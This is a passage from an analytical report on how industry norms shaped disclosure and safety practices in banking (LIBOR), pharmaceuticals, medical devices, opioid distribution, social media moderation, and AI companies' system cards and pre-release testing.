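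The judge at Hayes's trial had told the jury that if a submitter considered the bank's commercial interests at all, the figure could not legally be an honest answer. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong. A submission was an opinion about a rate that nobody could look up, and it was false only if the submitter didn't hold that opinion. Hayes said he had asked only for figures within the range that a submitter could honestly choose, and the jury should have decided whether to believe him. The judge at Palombo's trial had misdirected the jury in the same way, but less seriously.

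The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, and it said the same of Palombo. It did not find the two men innocent, approve of submitting rates to suit a trader, or overturn the regulators' findings against Barclays. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) announced that prosecutors would not seek a retrial. That August, they added that the same problem could affect five other people's cases.

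The appeals also did not concern banks that lowered their figures to blend in, which the UK Supreme Court mentioned only as background. But a submitter who thinks the answer is 5.50% and sends in 5.30% to avoid attention isn't choosing between two figures he considers equally good. On the court's account of the law, his figure would therefore be false, whatever the other 15 banks had submitted.

By then, Parliament had made the law clearer. The Financial Services Act 2012 made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement for use in setting a benchmark. Regulators also brought LIBOR under their supervision, and from 2013 the administrator waited three months before publishing each bank's figures, so a high figure no longer caused immediate alarm.

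The last LIBOR settings ended in 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025), although EURIBOR continues. Most new dollar contracts use SOFR, and sterling ones use SONIA. Administrators calculate both from the interest paid on actual overnight loans, not from a panel of banks' opinions.

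## How did common practice shape what drug and device makers disclosed?

Drug and device makers could blend in by staying quiet, whereas Barclays had to submit a figure every morning and could blend in only by changing it. The makers largely chose which trial results and product faults doctors heard about, and a company that withheld bad news looked much like its competitors. Few of these companies openly argued that everyone did it. Common practice mattered more because it shaped what regulators enforced and what doctors expected to hear.

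### Paroxetine and the unpublished trials

A company that pays for a clinical trial has a reason to publish it if the drug works and leave it unpublished if the drug doesn't. Suppose a company runs five trials of a drug that does nothing, and each trial has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that the drug works. The chance that at least one trial does so is 23%. If the company then publishes only the favorable results, every trial doctors know about will suggest that the drug works.

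Withholding information about trials was common for a long time. Goldacre (2015) wrote in *How to Get All Trials Reported* that trial methods and results were still "routinely withheld from doctors, researchers, and patients".

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) for fraud over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in the United States as Paxil. CNN/Money (2004) reported his claim that GSK had run at least five studies in children and adolescents but published only one. Spitzer alleged that the hidden data showed that the drug worked no better than a placebo in young people and in some cases made suicidal thoughts more likely. A leaked GSK memo about a 1998 trial had recommended managing the release of the data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact".

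According to California Healthline's *New York Attorney General Files Suit Against GlaxoSmithKline for Alleged Concealment*, New York's lawsuit was the first to contend that suppressing negative results was illegal. In Britain, prosecutors investigated whether GSK had delayed telling the regulator about risks to under-18s, but gave up because the laws in force at the time were too weak to offer a realistic prospect of conviction.

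Fox News' *GlaxoSmithKline Settles Paxil Related Suit* reported that GSK called Spitzer's charges "unfounded" and said it settled to avoid a long and expensive case. GSK doesn't appear to have argued that other drug makers did the same, so any appeal to common practice in this case is an inference by outsiders. It could have found examples, though. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) mentions that critics had accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that some of their painkillers increased the risk of heart disease.

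GSK paid $2.5 million and admitted nothing. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* also required it to post summaries of every study it had sponsored on its drugs and completed since late December 2000, and of older studies that would matter to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug GSK still promoted. For drugs already on sale, new summaries were due within ten months of a study's end, or eight if no journal had accepted an article about it. GSK's chief lawyer had to certify compliance every year for ten years.

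Companies often cite confidentiality as a reason for withholding results, and the settlement partly accepted it. GSK could delay a summary to protect a patent or meet a journal's requirements, and could withhold one if a contract with another company required it. But it had to make reasonable efforts to keep such terms out of future contracts and to get permission to publish under old ones, so it couldn't use its own contracts as a permanent excuse.

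The New York Sun's *GlaxoSmithKline Will Release Drug Studies* described GSK as the first major drug maker to agree to disclose all its studies. GSK's Paxil settlement went beyond the position of the industry's American trade association, according to Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*. Doctors would have learned less if GSK had offered only to meet the industry's standard.

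### Journals refuse unregistered trials

The settlement bound only one company, but a month later the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents leading journals, announced a rule that affected the whole industry. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, its member journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had listed it in a free public register run by a non-profit body. Researchers had to register trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 before enrolling anyone, and had until 13 September to register older ones.

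The rule was effective because a company had to register a trial before it knew the result. If it didn't, it couldn't publish a success in those journals, so to keep that option it had to reveal the existence of trials that might fail. Anyone could then notice when a registered trial never produced a published result.

Drug companies and researchers initially resisted the rule. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, writes that they feared it would be burdensome and stifle competition, but that the eventual response was "overwhelming". Registrations at ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, and at a Japanese register both peaked around September 2005. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of the Japanese register, attributes the peak mainly to the journals' announcement. Much of the peak probably came from a rush to list older trials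 before the deadline, because new registrations in Japan then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years.

Sim and Detmer note that companies had only partly complied with earlier laws on registration. Journal editors could enforce registration more easily than regulators, because they could check the register when a paper arrived and reject the paper without an investigation or a court case. Even so, *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 finding that 28% of trials published in ten of the most influential journals were unregistered, though some of those journals may not have required registration.

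### A legal deadline with few penalties

Registration shows that a trial exists, but not its results. In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completion. The law covers trials of products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but not the earliest safety tests of drugs or feasibility studies of devices. The requirement did not effectively begin until January 2018, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracker run by the Bennett Institute at Oxford. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that a federal court extended the requirement in February 2020 to trials from 2007 to 2017.

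Compliance is still poor. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covered and whose deadline had passed. The rest include trials that reported late, so fewer than 70.4% met the deadline. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the FDA didn't say which years it had examined. On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

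Late reporting is common elsewhere too. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that results from studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 took more than a year to appear on average. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a study which found that half of all trials of medicines in Europe were breaking a new transparency law. The European regulator announced measures to improve reporting in July 2026, after 20 health groups demanded action.

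On paper, the American penalties are severe. The FDA first sends the sponsor a warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice if the sponsor doesn't act. According to an FDA presentation, a sponsor who doesn't fix the problem within 30 days of the formal notice faces fines of up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

The FDA rarely goes beyond a pre-notice. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and only eight formal notices since 2021, or about one formal notice for every 375 trials in the March mailing. UAEM, a campaign group that wants more open medical research, found by 2024 that the FDA had never fined anyone for failing to report trial results. The group had petitioned the FDA to impose fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish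 its pre-notices. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*, reported that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026.

Nobody seems to have openly defended late reporting of trial results on the grounds that it was common. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The lawyers Wicks and Clissold reply that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible, and that sometimes the sponsor no longer exists.

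Those explanations are believable, but common practice may also have played a part. Companies build reliable systems for deadlines that somebody enforces. TranspariMED (2026), Bruckner's organisation, says that most recipients had never heard from the FDA about this duty before the March message. A manager who had never heard from the regulator, and who saw competitors miss the same deadline without penalty, had little reason to assign anyone the task. Widespread lateness protected each late company even if nobody cited it as a justification.

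Sponsors can do better when they are monitored. UAEM reports that formal notices usually brought compliance, although only five had been issued by then. The record is also better for the further studies that the FDA assigns to particular companies when it approves their drugs. RAPS's *Study* (2026) reports that companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the vast majority of the results.

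### Guidant's defibrillators

Device makers had a better reason than drug makers to stay silent. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes life-threatening. A patient who learns that a drug is dangerous can stop taking it, but replacing a faulty defibrillator requires an operation with its own risks.

In 2002 Guidant, an American device maker, was dealing with a fault that could make its Ventak Prizm 2 DR defibrillator short-circuit instead of delivering the shock. *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006) reconstructs what happened next.

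| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2002 | Guidant changes its manufacturing to fix the fault |
| May 2002 | Engineers open a formal review of the failures |
| November 2002 | Guidant introduces a version with a second fix |
| April 2003 | Engineers close the review |
| March 2004 | The heart-device division's chief medical officer hears of the failures in a casual chat with a sales representative |
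| November 2004 | Engineers reopen the review, after 21 failures |
| March 2005 | A 21-year-old student dies when his defibrillator short-circuits |
| May 2005 | *The New York Times* reports the fault, and Guidant warns doctors |
| June 2005 | Guidant recalls the device |

Guidant had reported the defects to the FDA, as the law required, but doctors would have struggled to find and interpret those reports. Meanwhile, surgeons implanted about 4,000 devices made before the fixes, including about 1,300 that Guidant had shipped from its own stock after it knew of the fault.

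The company defended itself on medical grounds, saying it had weighed the benefits of disclosure against the harm and concluded that replacing the devices was riskier than leaving them in. It knew of 26 failures, including the student's, in a model that about 24,000 people had received, or roughly one in 900. The true rate was probably higher, because a failure could go unnoticed if the patient died and nobody examined the device.

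There was good evidence that a warning could lead to unnecessary operations. In February 2005 a competitor, Medtronic, told doctors that a battery fault might affect between 0.2% and 1.5% of devices of one model. According to The New York Times' *Citing Flaws Maker Recalls Heart Devices*, about 13,000 of the 87,000 patients had their devices replaced. Even at 1.5%, about 1,300 devices would have had the fault, so surgeons replaced roughly ten for each one likely to fail. Myerburg and colleagues also cite a survey in which up to 30% of specialists recommended replacement when one device in 10,000 malfunctioned.

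But that defence applies only to people who already had the device. The 4,000 patients who received an unrepaired one after the first fix were going to have surgery anyway. If Guidant had warned their doctors, these patients could have received a repaired device at no extra surgical risk. The defence also doesn't justify Guidant making the choice for everyone. A doctor might reasonably replace the device in a patient who had already needed its shocks and leave it in one who never had.

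Guidant's handling of another model, the Contak Renewal, is harder to defend. In August 2004 the company stopped shipping units with a similar fault, but a committee then recommended that hospitals keep implanting the ones they already had. In January 2005 the committee considered waiting for firmer statistics, and noted that by the time it had them, doctors would have implanted most or all of the faulty units, "making the issue of pre-implant recall moot". According to FDAnews' *Court Documents Show Guidant Waited to Warn of Device Hazards*, Guidant also drafted a detailed warning letter to doctors but never sent it.

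The expert panel that Guidant commissioned to review its conduct appealed to common practice, but the company's own public defence didn't rely on it. Myerburg and colleagues wrote that Guidant's communication policies were "almost certainly operating within the norms of their industry", and blamed a lack of industry standards for some of Guidant's arbitrary decisions. They still concluded that patients had a right to the information. Medtronic's warning suggests that the norm wasn't universal, although the fault in Medtronic's devices was likely to affect a larger share of them.

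The panel thought the old policies had seemed to work when the industry was small. A fault that affects one device in 900 probably won't appear among 500 patients, but among 24,000 it will appear about 27 times. Guidant also told doctors about a problem only if a device performed worse than predicted or the company had advice that would help patients. Since its predictions allowed for some failures, a potentially fatal fault could cause no more failures than predicted and never trigger a warning.

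The panel recommended instead that Guidant refer even a single failure to internal reviewers and outside experts if the failure could cause death or serious injury, had a suspected cause and was likely to recur. The reviewers and experts would then decide whether to alert doctors. The panel also wanted reviewers to consider halting shipments of unrepaired devices and retrieving those in hospital stockrooms. It set no minimum number of failures, because one death from a design fault may matter more than several random breakdowns.

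The panel also addressed the fear that an open company would lose business to a secretive one. It argued that all manufacturers should publish reliability data in a standard format, so that none could gain an advantage by disclosing less. Guidant had kept silent and still lost business. Its American sales of these devices were 29% lower in the third quarter of 2005 than a year earlier, though the recalls themselves probably caused part of the fall. The Heart Rhythm Society, which represents specialists in this field, has since retired the panel's report as out of date.

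### Opioid distributors and suspicious orders

Wholesale distributors, which supply pharmacies with prescription opioids, complained instead about how little guidance the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) gave them on how a system for detecting suspicious orders should work. The DEA requires distributors to run such a system and to report suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones.

Legal Newsline's *'Business decision'* reports that the DEA wouldn't approve a distributor's system even if asked. A former DEA official called the design a "business decision", and an audit suggested that the agency should give more direction. In their defence, the distributors explicitly argued that the rule was unclear. That complaint has some merit, since copying other companies is an understandable way to guess what a regulator wants when it won't say. But the further claim, that a system was good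 enough because competitors used similar ones, is mostly an inference from how the distributors behaved.

Masters Pharmaceutical lost its DEA registration even though it used an ordinary system to check orders. The DEA had alleged that in 2007 and 2008 the company failed to report suspicious orders of the opioid hydrocodone from "rogue Internet pharmacies". Analysis Group's *Challenges and Opportunities* says that Masters, like other distributors, used a statistical algorithm to flag orders, which its staff then reviewed.

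In June 2017 the D.C. Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court, upheld the DEA's decision. According to Analysis Group, the decision depended partly on whether Masters was using all the data available to it to report the right orders. Other distributors' habits don't show what Masters could have known. National Law Review's *DEA Win Increases Pressure* called the ruling a blow to distributors everywhere, because the court's reading of the rules would make demands on almost all of them. The ruling left little room for a defence based on common practice, whether or not Masters had made one.

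Two distributors can also follow what sounds like the same practice with very different results. Suppose that out of 1,000 orders, 60 are unusually large, 60 break a pharmacy's normal pattern and 20 do both. A system that flags either problem catches 100 orders, while one that requires both catches 20. Each company can truthfully say that it screens orders with an algorithm, as the rest of the industry does. The Justice Department alleges that AmerisourceBergen's system flagged only orders that were unusual in both size and pattern, or extraordinarily unusual in pattern, and that the company knew this design would flag fewer orders.

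An unclear rule is a much weaker excuse once a company's own system has identified a problem. MWI Animal Health, a veterinary supplier owned by AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), paid $100,000 to resolve allegations that it hadn't reported unusually large orders of oxycodone. Investigators alleged that it continued to fill opioid orders after its own system had flagged one purchase for review, according to Bovine Veterinarian's *The DEA Investigation Behind MWI's $100,000 Settlement*. If that is right, MWI didn't need a DEA checklist or its competitors' example to know that the purchase called for a closer look.

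## How have social media platforms followed each other in loosening safeguards?

In the few years before 2025, Twitter, Meta and YouTube all cut staff, relaxed rules or closed research tools, often within months of each other. They rarely mentioned one another when they did so, but Meta named X (formerly Twitter) as its model when it announced in January 2025 that it would drop its American fact-checkers.

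### From Twitter's layoffs to Meta's notes

Elon Musk bought Twitter, which he later renamed X, in October 2022. People often say other platforms then copied him, but the evidence for that varies a lot.

| Date | Change | What the company said about competitors | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Twitter lays off about half its staff; five days later Meta announces 11,000 job cuts | Meta blamed over-hiring, a weak economy and more competition, not Twitter's example | Timing only |
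| June 2023 | YouTube stops removing false claims that fraud decided past US presidential elections | Nothing; it said the rule could curtail political speech | Timing only |
| February 2023 and August 2024 | Twitter ends free access to its data; Meta closes CrowdTangle, a research tool | Nothing; Meta said it had a better replacement | Timing only, and Meta's retreat began first |
| January 2025 | Meta announces the end of US fact-checking | "We've seen this approach work on X" | Stated by Meta |

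Meta can't have planned its 11,000 job cuts in the five days after Twitter's layoffs. Both rounds of layoffs also covered the whole company, so the totals don't show how many safety staff left. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety at the time, said that his department lost about 15% of its people in the first round, compared with about 50% across the company. The best evidence of Musk's influence is from June 2023, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Musk's changes had probably been good for the industry, because other executives had wanted to make similar changes but were shy about it. But Zuckerberg was praising a leaner company with fewer layers of management, and he didn't say that platforms needed fewer moderators.

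The changes to election rules are even weaker evidence that the platforms copied each other. Twitter had stopped enforcing its own rule against false claims about the 2020 election in March 2021, 19 months before Musk arrived. Meta was allowing advertisers to make such claims by 2022. YouTube was the last of the three to loosen its rules, and it may have worried about being the strictest. It may also have believed, as it said, that the rule no longer did much to prevent violence. The passage of time since the election could have led all three companies to similar decisions without any copying.

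Before Musk bought Twitter, Meta had also begun to abandon CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders see which public posts were spreading. It broke up the team in 2021 and stopped accepting new users in January 2022. CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to academics and non-profit researchers but excludes most commercial newsrooms. Twitter's new prices for large-scale access to its data started at about $42,000 a month. As a result, outsiders lost much of their ability to check what either platform was doing. The European Commission has since used EU law against such restrictions, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

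### What Meta copied from X

Under Meta's old programme, independent organisations rated posts, and Meta labelled those rated false and showed them to fewer people. Under the new one, volunteers write notes that add context. X's version publishes a note only if people who have usually disagreed in the past rate it helpful. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch in 2021, according to ITIF's *Meta Community Notes and Content Moderation in a Free Market* (2025), so this safeguard also predates Musk's ownership.

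Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, wrote in a blog post quoted by PBS that Meta had seen the Community Notes approach work on X. He was using a competitor's practice as evidence, so the strength of his argument depends on what X's experience showed. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* points out that Twitter had designed notes to complement other moderation, such as internal teams and automated systems that labelled obvious falsehoods. Success in that role wouldn't show that notes could replace professional fact-checkers.

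Meta changed how it ranks posts as well as how it labels them. Its ranking rules do not reduce the reach of posts with notes. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, which relied on unnamed sources and an internal document, reported that Meta also told the teams that rank posts to stop penalising misinformation.

Other platforms adopted user-written notes without dropping their existing safeguards. YouTube began testing notes in June 2024, and TikTok announced its own version in April 2025 as an addition to its fact-checking.

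### Did the earlier rules suppress legitimate speech?

Meta's main argument for the change was that its moderation systems had "gone too far" and made "too many mistakes", according to OPB's *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes* (2025). That argument didn't depend on what competitors did. Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistaken, when Meta was removing millions of items a day. If that is right, Meta was wrongly deleting hundreds of thousands of posts daily, and loosening the rules that caused those deletions was a correction.

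Platforms can move together towards too much restriction as well as too little. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son, and Facebook reduced the story's reach while it waited for fact-checkers. Twitter soon reversed its decision, and Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Facebook shouldn't have demoted the story. Facebook also banned claims that the coronavirus was man-made, then lifted the ban in May 2021 as scientists took the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously.

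FIRE, an American free-speech group, says that users who think a platform censors their side unfairly will move to one where they meet fewer opposing views, which makes them more extreme. It welcomed Meta's recognition of the problem but was unsure whether the new policy would solve it. ITIF, a technology think tank, wanted governments to let platforms experiment with different models.

This is a serious case for narrower rules and more careful removals, but a weaker one for ending fact-checking, because Meta's fact-checkers didn't remove posts. Meta's own systems and moderators made the removals, and the estimate of one or two mistakes in ten was about those. The laptop story does count against the fact-checking system, since Facebook demoted it before anyone had checked it, but Meta could have fixed that by waiting for the fact-checkers' verdict before demoting a story.

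### What happened to false and harmful posts

Meta's fact-checking in Europe gives an idea of how much fact-checking it gave up in the United States. Meta's *Report March 2025* (2025) says that in the second half of 2024 the company used more than 150,000 fact-checking articles to label and slow the spread of over 27 million Facebook items in the EU. One article could cover many copies of the same claim. These figures don't measure how many people would have believed the posts or how many labels were wrong.

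*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) reports that adding a community note to a post on X cut its later reposts by almost half. But posts spread fastest early on, and notes often arrive late, so reposts over a post's whole life fell by little more than a tenth.

EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports an analysis by the publication Indicator, which found community notes on just 3% of flagged Instagram posts, compared with 20.5% on X. It also cites a study in which people who had broken the rules once posted less misinformation after a note corrected them, while repeat offenders posted more. If Meta's notes appear on far fewer posts than X's do, the success of notes on X is weak evidence that they will work on Instagram. Meta has nevertheless begun testing them in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board,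 a semi-independent body that reviews its decisions, warned that notes can't replace professional fact-checking there.

Meta reported that in the first quarter of 2025, bullying and harassment rose from 6 or 7 of every 10,000 views on Facebook to 7 or 8, and violent and graphic content rose from 6 or 7 to about 9. It also said that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. The figures on harmful content count only posts that break Meta's rules, and Meta had narrowed its rules on hateful conduct in January. They therefore exclude posts that the new rules allow, as well as misinformation, so the increase in harm may be less modest than it looks beside the large drop in errors.

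### The EU disinformation code

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation provides a clearer record, because each company had to list what it was promising and explain what it had dropped. The 2022 version was voluntary, and by January 2025 it had 40 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Twitter had also signed but withdrew in 2023.

According to the European Commission, the code became part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, on 1 July 2025. Independent auditors now check each year whether companies keep the promises they made under the code. It also serves as a benchmark for judging whether the largest platforms are doing enough about the risks they create.

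All four companies cut their commitments before that happened. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* counted the measures that 11 of their services had signed up to. The average fell from 77 out of 132 in 2022 to 53 in January 2025, a drop of 31%. Microsoft's three services each gave up more than half of theirs, TikTok 37%, and Facebook and Instagram about 15%.

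Some cuts are easy to defend. TikTok dropped 24 measures on political advertising because it bans political adverts, although Democracy Reporting International argues that the public still needs to know how well such bans work. The cuts to fact-checking were the deepest and are harder to explain. The counts below come from Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025).

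| Service | Fact-checking measures, 2022 | Fact-checking measures, 2025 | Position in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn (Microsoft) | 11 | 0 | Measures out of proportion to its risks |
| YouTube (Google) | 11 | 0 | Not "relevant, pertinent and practicable" |
| Google Search | 9 | 0 | Same as YouTube |
| TikTok | 11 | 8 | Several depend on other platforms |
| Facebook and Instagram (Meta), each | 11 | 9 | Under review because of Community Notes |

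LinkedIn's explanation is hard to reconcile with its 2024 risk assessment, which rated election misinformation as a high risk and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards. Neither LinkedIn nor Google justified its withdrawal by pointing to competitors. Both faced the same new audits at the same time as the other companies, which is enough to explain why so many cut their promises in the same month.

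In the form it signed on 17 January 2025, TikTok (2025) made some of its fact-checking promises depend on whether companies with similar services made them too. This condition applied to five of the eight measures it kept, including agreements with fact-checkers across the EU and the use of their findings on its platform. TikTok said a collective approach would make the measures more effective.

TikTok's condition that similar services also take part is more justified for some measures than for others. TikTok declined to help build a shared database of fact-checks because the platforms hadn't agreed on the project or how to pay for it, and no company can run a shared database alone. But when a fact-checker finds that a TikTok video is false, TikTok's users benefit whether or not YouTube employs fact-checkers too. Like Google DeepMind's competitor clause, TikTok's condition is also too vague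 to apply, because it doesn't say which services are similar or how many of them must take part.

If YouTube counts as a similar service, TikTok's condition was unmet from the start. Weatherbed (2025), in *Google rejects EU fact-checking commitments for Search and YouTube*, reported Google's refusal on the day TikTok signed. Three days later, Meta (2025), which had kept most of its measures, warned in its own form that it might change them as it introduced notes. TikTok could have used either Google's refusal or Meta's warning as a reason to leave.

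TikTok hadn't done so a year later. Its *Report March 2026* (2026) lists 13 fact-checking partners in Europe, who reviewed 13,072 videos in the EU in the second half of 2025. TikTok removed 1,589 videos as a result, or about 0.7% of those it removed for misinformation. This percentage understates the fact-checkers' influence, because they also help write the guidance that moderators use for the rest, but it suggests that TikTok could drop them without changing its removal figures much. The condition has not harmed Europeans so far, but it leaves TikTok free to argue later that Google released it from its promise.

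Platforms may also have weakened their written commitments more than their actual practices. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from a network of European fact-checkers, says that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years before formally abandoning them. A company that expects an audit has good reason to delete a promise it never kept. Deleting it makes the record more accurate but gives up the chance to hold the company to its word. Botan (2026), in *Accountability in name only*, found that the code's promises of transparency remained largely unfulfilled and that fact-checkers were still shut out of the systems they were supposed to support.

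### The young users' trials of 2026

American juries have begun to judge features that most large platforms share, such as endless feeds. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman's mental health. TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026) notes that a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate child safety case the day before.

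Neither Meta nor YouTube appears to have based its defence in Los Angeles on common practice. The first three questions on the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) were whether Meta was negligent in designing or running Instagram, whether that negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, and whether Meta should have known that the design was likely to be dangerous for minors. Jurors answered yes to all three, and gave the same answers about YouTube. Industry custom can be evidence in a negligence case, but both companies lost this one despite having similar features.

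Meta's settlement over social media harms to children ties part of its payment to what its competitors do. Meta reached the deal with 52 attorneys general in August 2026, less than ten days into a federal trial in Oakland, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. It admitted no wrongdoing. EUalive's *Meta's up to $17.1 Bn settlement over social media harms to children* (2026) describes a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram for users under 18, night-time blocks that only parents can lift, and an independent auditor. Meta will pay about $12.1 billion over ten years, and roughly $5 billion more only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap adopt comparable safeguards.

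This condition works differently from TikTok's. Meta owes most of the money even if the other platforms do nothing. It pays more if they follow, but then it no longer has to worry that teenagers will leave Instagram for an app without a time limit. The states can collect billions more by getting similar terms from Meta's competitors. The safety reforms may also depend on those competitors, since Gulf News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) describes them as tied to similar action by TikTok and YouTube. If any of the reforms lapse when those platforms refuse, the least willing platform would limit how well children are protected.

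Techdirt's *Meta Just Paid Nearly $17 Billion* (2026) objects that Meta has bought the right to write the child safety rules for everyone else. A time limit that suits a company of Meta's size may not suit a small forum, and Meta's competitors had no part in the negotiations. But the states also negotiated these terms, and they could ask other kinds of platforms for different ones.

### When copying raised standards

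Platforms have also copied each other's safeguards against images of child abuse. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist, developed PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a short code called a hash. A platform can compare the hash of each new upload with the hashes of known abuse images to recognise copies, even resized ones. Microsoft gave the technology away, and Facebook, Twitter and Google adopted it. American law requires platforms to report abuse images they find but doesn't generally require them to search, so much of this scanning went beyond the legal minimum.

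Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist material in December 2016. After a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook shared hashes of more than 800 versions of the video so other companies could block them without finding each one themselves.

Copying raised standards here because each platform that joined could use the other companies' searches, which made its own work cheaper, and because no mainstream platform wanted to attract customers by hosting child abuse. Fact-checking has neither advantage to the same degree. It costs money every month, and the posts it slows down are often popular.

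The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that when platforms decide together what to remove, outsiders can't see who made a decision or challenge it. If one company wrongly labels a video of a war crime as terrorist propaganda and adds its hash to the platforms' shared list, other platforms may block the video automatically. To outsiders, each platform would seem to have judged the video separately, and the person who filmed it may never learn which company made the mistake.

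Douek doesn't oppose all cooperation, and her objection is much weaker for child abuse images, which are illegal almost everywhere and fairly easy to define. An outside audit of the list kept by America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children confirmed that 99.99% of the entries reviewed belonged there. A terrorism list would be much harder to audit, because governments and platforms disagree about who is a terrorist, and the same footage can be propaganda in one post and evidence or news in another.

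## Have AI companies' testing, disclosure and security followed their competitors up or down?

AI companies' practices have weakened in some ways and improved in others. Since 2023, companies have published system cards late or not at all, shortened their tests and withdrawn promises to pause. They have also adopted safety frameworks, strengthened their protections against biological weapons and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. They seldom gave competitors as the reason for these changes. When critics accused a company of breaking a safety commitment, it usually replied that the commitment didn't cover the model in question.

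### Late and missing system cards

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House to report publicly on each significant new model. The promise applied to models more powerful than the industry's best, but it didn't specify whether that meant the best models of July 2023 or the best on the day of release. Under the second reading, a company can launch a powerful model without reporting on it if another company already sells a more powerful one.

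Three releases in 2025 drew complaints.

| Model | Release | System card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 16 April, 22 days later | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | None | It wasn't a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | 20 August, 42 days later | None, though an adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

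Google opened its "experimental" model to people with free accounts within a week, so the label made little practical difference. OpenAI had a better case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, since the model was less capable than OpenAI's o3, which came out with a card the same week, and OpenAI posted some of GPT-4.1's safety results online a month later. But a weaker model can have faults of its own, and GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, which did get a card.

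Competition may well have hurried all three launches. None of the companies said so, and there is no sign that any of them withheld a card because another had. But two employees of xAI's competitors, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a card, and xAI published one about five weeks later.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, suggests a wider decline. Its average score out of 100 rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies in 2025, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. Scores that year ranged from 14, for xAI and the image company Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. A company's claim to disclose as much as its industry does could therefore refer to very different levels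 of disclosure.

### Shorter tests

The best evidence that a competitor's plans shortened a test concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In September 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that staff had only nine days for their safety tests and that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which began the day after the release. OpenAI was responding to the date of Google's conference rather than to how long Google tested its own models.

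In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That could be a complete answer, as it could be for Larch, because running the same tests faster loses nothing. But an automated test finds only the problems it was designed to find. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparison of what its long and short tests found, so outsiders have to decide whether to believe the company or the unnamed testers.

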